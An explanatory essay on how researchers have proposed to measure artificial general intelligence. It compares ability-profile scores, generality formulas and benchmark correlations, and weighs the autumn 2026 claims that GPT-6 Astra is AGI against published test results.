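*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its choice of tasks on the abilities listed in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of factor analysis. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying abilities that could explain why people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow ones, such as mentally rotating a shape, at the bottom.

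Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the paper, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived ten abilities for machines from the rest. Each is worth 10% of the total.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
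|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
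| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; copy a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Long-term memory storage did not improve. The project website from Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared that November, took its AI scores from their paper. The 57% score is therefore a year older than the models that have since saturated ARC-AGI-3.

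The total depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 72% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted three times as much as the other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero on memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile.

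*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. The geometric mean, which AI GameStore uses, is another. If each ability is scored out of 100, GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its memory score is zero. Replacing that zero with 1, as AI GameStore does, gives about 39. The drop from the plain average of 57 reflects how uneven the profile is, though its size depends on the arbitrary choice of 1.

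Hendrycks and colleagues also object to what they call capability contortions, in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier conversations before each answer. A calendar's owner might not care whether the assistant remembers her dislike of early starts or looks it up in a file. But rereading takes more computation as the record grows, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. Researchers could check this claim about performance with a year-long calendar test, without deciding what counts as real memory.

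This kind of breadth is quite different from what XLand or Melting Pot tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* approves of fixing the list in advance, because a system then can't pass by excelling at a favourable selection. But the paper notes that breadth here means covering different domains rather than coping with new conditions. The weights support this objection. The test closest to what ARC-AGI-3 requires, in which the system has to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its choices, is worth 1% of the total, and GPT-5 scored zero on it.

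Explicit tests of understanding other minds are worth another 2%. In the paper's example, Mary buys a can of crisps that have gone mouldy inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know. Hendrycks and colleagues note that other parts of the list, such as recognising emotions in faces, also draw on social ability. But the questions about Mary don't require the system to deal with someone who replies, bargains or changes her mind, so it could answer them all correctly and still negotiate badly with colleagues.

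A test that isolates an ability in people may not isolate it in a machine. Researchers working on the C-test found that specialised programs did reasonably well on some IQ tests. Morris and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before using them. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a partial safeguard: they define tasks instead of fixed sets of questions, and advise testers to rephrase questions in case a model was trained on the originals.

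### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) gives social ability a more prominent place. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Shane Legg, who proposed the universal intelligence formula with Hutter, is a co-author.

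Social cognition includes reading social cues, reasoning about what others believe and want, and acting on social norms. The list includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception under social skills, with a note that the last two could be harmful. The Concordia contest tested something much closer to these abilities than to a question about mouldy crisps.

The proposed tests would be held-out and vary in format and difficulty, and an independent third party would check them. Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI systems with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and get the same instructions and tools as the system. A system's profile would give the percentage of people it outperforms in each faculty, such as 99% in reasoning but 30% in social cognition. The profile would be more informative than a single total,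 and the sample would be more representative than the ten or so players per game in AI GameStore.

Even so, a system above the human median in all ten faculties would be better than a typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one adult in a thousand would be above the median in every one (1/2¹⁰ = 1/1024). People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the actual share is higher, but most people still fall below the median in at least one faculty.

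Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, the DeepMind team would test a whole system, including its built-in tools. They accept that the result would then depend on the harness, and that some tools would invalidate some tests. For example, a system that searches the internet for the date of a battle has not shown that it remembers history. They treat response speed as important but separate from the ten faculties, whereas it makes up a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*.

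The profiles in the DeepMind paper are hypothetical, and no real system has a score. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. These gaps matter because evaluators could easily fill in only the parts of a profile that have good tests and then treat it as complete. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a public contest to design tests for five abilities.

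A more basic uncertainty is whether strength in all ten faculties would lead to success in varied environments. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. That seems plausible, but it doesn't follow that a system strong in every faculty would succeed. An assistant might pass separate tests of memory, planning and negotiation, yet forget mid-negotiation that it owes a colleague a favour. The two composite faculties are meant to catch such failures. Burnell and colleagues say that research still has to establish how each faculty relates to practical performance, and they consider it critical to test a system on the actual work before anyone uses it.

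### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a test has ten kinds of task, with ten tasks of each kind, spaced evenly from very easy to very hard. A generalist solves the five easiest tasks of each kind. A specialist solves every task of five kinds and none of the others. Both score 50 out of 100, but most people would call only the generalist broad.

In 2021, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published a measure that captures this difference without sorting the tasks into kinds. It uses ψ(h), the proportion of tasks a system solves at difficulty h, which here runs from 0 to 10. The generalist's ψ is 1 up to difficulty 5 and 0 above it, while the specialist's is 0.5 throughout. The measure then combines two quantities.

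- Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. It is 5 × 1 = 5 for the generalist and 10 × 0.5 = 5 for the specialist.
- H is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solved. It is 2.5 for the generalist and 5 for the specialist.

If a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond, H is exactly half of Ψ. The spread measures how far the system departs from that pattern:

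S = √(Ψ · (2H − Ψ)).

Generality is 1/S, which is infinite when the spread S is zero, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also give a version that runs from −1 to 1. The table adds a contrary system that solves only the harder half of every kind.

| | Capability | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Generality (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Specialist | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
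| Contrary system | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | −1 |

The specialist gets a low score because it fails at easy tasks while solving hard ones. This measure resembles Armstrong's idea that a general intelligence should not perform stupidly, but it gives a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no judgment. It also separates generality from capability, so an assistant with modest abilities that handles every simple request can be more general than an excellent mathematician who can't book a train ticket.

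The measure worked fairly well on letter series like those in the C-test. The researchers compared 48 people with 12 computer systems and defined the difficulty of each series by a computable measure of its complexity. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved many of the hard series but missed easy ones that followed other patterns, so they were less general than most of the people.

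However, it can't detect weakness at kinds of tasks that the test leaves out. If the test had contained only the specialist's five kinds, the specialist would have solved everything and had a spread of zero. The result also depends on how difficulty is measured. Leading models can now solve research-level mathematics problems, while other models have struggled to walk up to an object in a Game Boy game and use it. A scale based on human difficulty would treat that combination in a single model as a lack of generality. That suits a test for human-level AI, but a scale based on computing steps might order the same tasks quite differently.

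In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose replacing the notion of intelligence with generality. They argue that researchers who try to measure intelligence unnecessarily assume that a fixed set of tasks can represent it and that it is a real property inside a system. They would ask only how widely and reliably a system performs. They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. A robot prepared only for handball and badminton fails at polo, while one optimised across all three sports is flexible.

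The example doesn't show much, because the successful engineer also knew that polo was on the list. Dhar and colleagues say that evaluators need only specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks when they run the test, but choosing that sample is the difficult part. They have a good argument against relying on a simple average, since two systems with the same average can fail on very different tasks, as the generalist and the specialist do.

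For this reason they adopt the idea of spread from the 2021 paper, but their formula is different:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks solved. This gives the generalist a spread of 3.2 and the specialist 6.5, which is the right order. But a system that solved all 100 tasks would have a spread of 9.1, and so would count as less general than the specialist. The original formula gives that system a spread of zero, and is clearly the better of the two.

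### When scores rise together

All of these proposals require many tests, and the strongest argument against them is that a few might be enough. Charles Spearman found that people who did well on some mental tests usually did well on the others. Psychologists describe this pattern with a general factor, g, a single number per person that accounts for much of the variation in scores. If AI systems show the same pattern, building hundreds of environments would be a waste of effort, because a tester could use a system's scores on three or four narrow benchmarks to infer roughly how it would do on the rest.

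There is evidence that AI capabilities tend to rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate highly with the amount of computation used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. If each capability rises with computation, the capabilities will also tend to correlate with one another. In AI GameStore, the seven models ranked in almost the same order on games as on an index of quite different benchmarks.

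The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, is useful for the same reason. A common way to build such a scale is item response theory, which Burnell and colleagues suggest for combining tasks within a faculty. In a simple version, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and the probability of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 2 points higher succeeds 88% of the time. The method can compare models that took different tests if the tests overlap enough. But it assumes one number describes each model adequately, and GPT-6 Astra's uneven scores in mathematics and software engineering show that this is only roughly true.

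Even results from one kind of puzzle don't always show a strong general factor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 496 people 23 mazes where the goal was to find the route that collected the most dots. In a factor analysis, no single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance. Some individuals were still very general by the 2021 measure, because they solved the easier mazes consistently and failed mainly on the hard ones. Conversely, a population with a strong general factor can include a few extreme specialists.

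The correlations between AI scores may also have a cause that has little to do with general ability. In a primary school, children with bigger feet tend to read better because they tend to be older. Shoe size therefore helps predict how well a child reads, but doesn't affect it. Similarly, larger models trained on more text may improve at law, chemistry and programming together because the text covers all three. The correlation would then depend on how developers usually train models, and could disappear if they trained them differently.

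Developers have strong reasons to concentrate on a benchmark once it becomes important. NVARC won the 2025 ARC contest with a small model trained on artificial puzzles, and nobody would infer from its score how well it writes a contract. A few narrow scores can therefore be a reasonable guide to the breadth of ordinary general-purpose models, but they are much less reliable for a system whose developers have concentrated on those tests.

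Correlations also can't be used to detect weaknesses that all systems share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. If every model in a study scores zero on a test, that test can't correlate with anything, because its scores don't vary. A factor analysis could find a very strong general factor among the remaining tests and miss the memory deficit. Similarly, game rankings in AI GameStore closely matched benchmark rankings, even though every model scored below a tenth of the human median. Such shared gaps matter more than how the models rank when judging whether a system is human-level.

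The choice of tests has a similar effect. On only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which are the easiest subjects to turn into exams, GPT-5 would score 29 out of 30, or 97%. Including the other seven abilities lowers its total to 57%. Models with strong exam results have also done badly at unfamiliar games.

Dhar and colleagues add evidence that results on different benchmarks don't always match, even when all the benchmarks use text. They compared models' results on ARC-AGI with their results on LMArena, which measures which answers people prefer, and found considerably different trends. Strong ARC-AGI scores also did not reliably go with strong scores on question answering, extracting information or programming. This counts against using ARC-AGI alone as a stand-in for other benchmarks. It is weaker evidence against a general factor, because individual tests can be poor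 indicators of such a factor even if it exists, and because human preference partly reflects style.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

A tester could also examine what each task requires instead of relying on correlations. Zhou and colleagues take this approach in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), using 18 rubrics they wrote to rate a task's demands. According to *Scales++* (2025), the language model GPT-4o reads each task and rates it from 0 to 5 on dimensions such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, spatial reasoning, and understanding other minds. The purpose is to explain what existing benchmarks measure, build an ability profile for each AI system, and predict whether it will succeed at tasks it has not attempted.

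Suppose a system usually succeeds at tasks that need up to level 4 in logical reasoning but fails at tasks that need more than level 2 in understanding other minds. Arranging a meeting for four people whose free hours are listed might need level 2 in logic and level 0 in understanding minds, so the system should succeed. Arranging one for four people who exaggerate how busy they are might need the same logic but level 4 in understanding minds, so it should fail. A benchmark score of 80% on scheduling would not support either prediction unless the tester knew which kind of meeting the benchmark contained.

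This is a more promising way to learn about broad ability from narrow tests. Anyone can check the predictions by giving the system the new tasks. The ratings also expose gaps in a benchmark. If no task in a collection rates above 1 for understanding other minds, a perfect score on that collection doesn't show whether a system can negotiate. *Scales++* uses the ratings to select a small subset of tasks, which should keep much of the reduction in testing expected from the argument from correlations.

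However, the prediction can only account for demands that somebody has written a rubric for. None of the 16 dimensions in *Scales++* covers remembering things for weeks or reacting in time, so two tasks that differed only in those respects would get the same ratings. GPT-4o also rates each task from its written prompt. That is enough for an exam question, but the demands of an environment with co-players depend on what the co-players do. Running with Scissors requires little understanding of others against an opponent who always collects rock, and much more against one who picks up a few items as a bluff, although the rules are the same.

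## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is general intelligence

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left others to judge whether it was AGI, but added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Tech Trenches, *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*). He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

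Neither man gave a definition. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes remarks Brockman made to another outlet, in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold, without committing to one of them. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra’yı duyurdu* reports his grounds, which are that AI models now solve mathematical problems that had been open for a century, and that people can use them to speed up the economy and help in their personal lives. It also quotes his claim that Astra can do anything a person can do with a computer. That claim is the easiest to test, because it covers a range of tasks that somebody could sample.

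Huang had made a similar announcement earlier in 2026, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. By AGI he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. In his September post, Huang said Astra was trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, as Fortune (2026) reports. He clearly does, though that doesn't make his claim false.

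### Which tests Astra has taken

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and notes that no generally accepted test exists.

Some of the evidence comes from tests of Astra itself. ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, and OpenAI reported results in computer use, programming, science and professional work. The society could cite only earlier GPT models for two older proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test. In the Lovelace Test, a machine has to produce something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Other abilities on the society's list, including Atari games, robotics and driving, have no direct result for Astra and don't appear in OpenAI's launch tables.

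The society also distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it, so the proof provides little evidence about whether Astra is AGI.

The table gives some of the scores that OpenAI published at launch.

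| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2%, Claude Opus 5 |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5%, Claude Opus 5 |
| AutomationBench (work automation) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 57.2% | not given | 65.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 |

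The Astra scores in the table come from OpenAI, which ran its models in its research environment or through its commercial service and reported the best score at any level of reasoning effort. The Next Web reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch. More importantly for a claim about human-level ability, the tables compare Astra with other models but not with people, so a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench might be far below an office worker's or slightly above it.

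### Richness, diversity and co-players in the results

OSWorld 2.0 provides some evidence about richness. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra spent about 40 minutes on each task, much longer than a game in AI GameStore. But OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, and it reported a partial score, which gives credit for unfinished work. A model that completed half the tasks and got 45% of the way through each of the others would score 72.5%, so the partial score doesn't show how often Astra completed a task.

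None of the launch results tests a task as long as managing a calendar for a year. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can keep notes when its working record fills up and search the older parts of the record. Brockman told Stratechery that how a system stores its memories is a detail, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. Hendrycks and colleagues would object that relying on notes and search uses one strength to hide a weakness. For a test of breadth, Brockman seems right that the mechanism doesn't matter, but someone still has to show that the notes work over months. Astra scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving items from very long texts, but an assistant would also have to recognise in March that a note from the previous June had become important.

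The evidence for diversity is much stronger. OpenAI published more than 30 results on Astra's capabilities, in subjects as different as drug chemistry, engineering design and software security. On a test of reading string quartet sheet music, Astra scored 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A single model produced all these results, whereas Agent57 needed a separate network for each Atari game.

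However, the argument for breadth depends on situations nobody prepared the system for, and OpenAI says it gave Astra targeted training for professional environments. Two results suggest that preparation could matter a great deal. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Because models might have encountered those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The recent flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of preparation. Still, Astra's perfect score on the old flaws was a poor guide to its success on the new ones.

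OpenAI also left out GDPval, its own test of tasks from 44 occupations. Tech Trenches considers GDPval the company's closest test of its 2018 charter's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The missing score doesn't show that Astra did badly. Even a high score wouldn't settle the claim, because GDPval tests single tasks rather than jobs that last for months.

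There is almost no evidence of how well Astra deals with other agents. OpenAI published no score for negotiating, cooperating or competing with them. It says that Astra asks the user a question when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. This would help a calendar assistant, but a user who wants the task done is an unusually easy agent to deal with. Turing's game involves a person who is trying to expose the machine, but the evidence from that game comes from earlier models.

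### OmniaBench and its 354 kinds of setting

*OmniaBench* (July 2026), a suite by teams at Huawei Cloud and Peking University, comes closer to combining the three kinds of breadth. It contains 1,431 tasks in 354 domains, which the researchers derived from app stores, product documents and industry classifications. For each domain, they used information about real applications to build a small simulated world, with records that the model can't see directly and about 65 tools for reading or changing them. In some tasks, a simulated user with its own personality answers questions, adds requirements and decides when the work is finished.

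On a harder subset of 644 OmniaBench tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 58.5% at the first attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 57.1%. The paper came out before Astra and gives no score for it, and OpenAI did not include OmniaBench in its launch results. Astra's score is hard to guess from GPT-5.6 Sol's, because Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench but gained only seven points on OSWorld 2.0.

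The researchers' comparison with earlier suites shows that these were often broad in one way but narrow in another. GDPval covers 44 occupations, but each task takes a single exchange. Vending-Bench, a test of running a business, lasts for 3,000 to 6,000 messages but consists of one task. VitaBench has simulated users and conversations of 50 to 100 turns but covers only three domains.

OmniaBench varies its subjects much more than its format, as Watson's quiz questions did, because the model acts in every domain by sending messages and calling tools. The simulated users can be demanding, but they want the agent to succeed. A suite for human-level AI would also need agents with competing goals, such as colleagues who want the same meeting room.

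### The case that language models already have enough breadth

In February 2026, seven months before Astra, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that existing language models were already AGI. Their fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. If they are right, AGI existed before Brockman and Huang announced it.

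According to the university's account by Johnson, they argue that general intelligence requires breadth, meaning ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. It does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or mastery of every task, since no person has that. A generally intelligent system also does not have to work like a human brain or surpass human abilities.

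Chen and colleagues then assess three increasingly demanding levels of evidence instead of a single test. The first level is ordinary literacy and adequate conversation. They could point to a March 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The second level includes gold-medal performance in olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They conclude that leading models reach the first two levels, and that the third is more than we require of people.

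They are right that a general mind need not master everything, since hardly anyone would reach even the "competent" level defined by Morris and colleagues. But someone who can't keep accounts can usually learn to, and the levels of evidence give little indication of whether GPT-6 Astra could learn an unfamiliar job.

The levels also increase in difficulty more than in variety. An olympiad medal is good evidence that a person has many ordinary abilities, because people who can win one nearly always have them. That inference is much less reliable for machines. GPT-5.2, a leading model of that winter, repeated mistakes in AI GameStore that people soon stopped making. Astra may well do better, but the claim should then be supported with its own results in such games.

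To answer the objection that language models have no bodies, Chen and colleagues cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. His example counts against requiring a robot body, but not against requiring rich environments or other agents, because Hawking dealt with colleagues, students and family for decades.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term AGI originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, which is different from success on benchmarks. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support. The distinction is a good reason to ask for evidence other than benchmark results, but Legg and Hutter's formula sets no threshold for AGI, so it can rank two systems without settling whether either one qualifies.

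The blog post *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes a more radical objection from the philosopher Edward Feser. He thinks all the evidence amounts to the Turing test, which can't distinguish genuine intelligence from a clever simulation. If he is right, even a perfect record in a thousand varied environments wouldn't answer his objection, because it is about what intelligence is and the argument for breadth is about what a system can do.

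### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He pointed instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, had agreed on for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. According to AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight or more of them as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

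Two of the tasks are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to explain the characters' motives. Others are to learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, write biographies and legal briefs without inventing facts or cases, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

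Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The pass mark strengthens the objection, because a system that managed the seven other tasks would still need one more to pass, which would mean doing something very few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues' warning against demanding more of machines than of people applies here. The seven other tasks alone would be a fairer test of human-level ability, though still hard for any one person.

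The ten tasks are diverse, but they cover the other kinds of breadth less well. Only the video-game task clearly requires the system to explore an environment, and none requires it to deal with agents whose aims conflict with its own. A system could pass eight of them and still be very bad at arranging a meeting among rivals.

According to the aggregator 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, Marcus credits Astra with only one or two of the ten tasks. This report is second-hand and doesn't identify them. Astra's part in formalising the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the task about proofs, but one proof is much less than Marcus and Brundage ask for. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video-game task, although the ARC-AGI-3 games are far simpler than most commercial ones.

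### Testing Brockman's claim directly

The debate continued through the autumn without a decisive new test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. This is a reason to doubt whether people can safely give such a system a wide range of work, but it doesn't show that the system couldn't do the work. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, the Australian Computer Society's publication, that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it.

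A test proposed at the start of the year would fit Brockman's claim about computers quite well. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) suggests giving an AI system or a skilled professional a computer with internet access and several days of work that a judge has designed in secret. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. The system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

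Such a test would be rich, because the work lasts for days and the candidate has to learn it. It would also have co-players, the callers, who can be confused, angry or dishonest. But one job provides no diversity, and a system might happen to suit call centres. The judges would need to draw many jobs at random from those that people do on computers, much as AI GameStore tries to sample games. With enough jobs, they could estimate how much of that work Astra can do.
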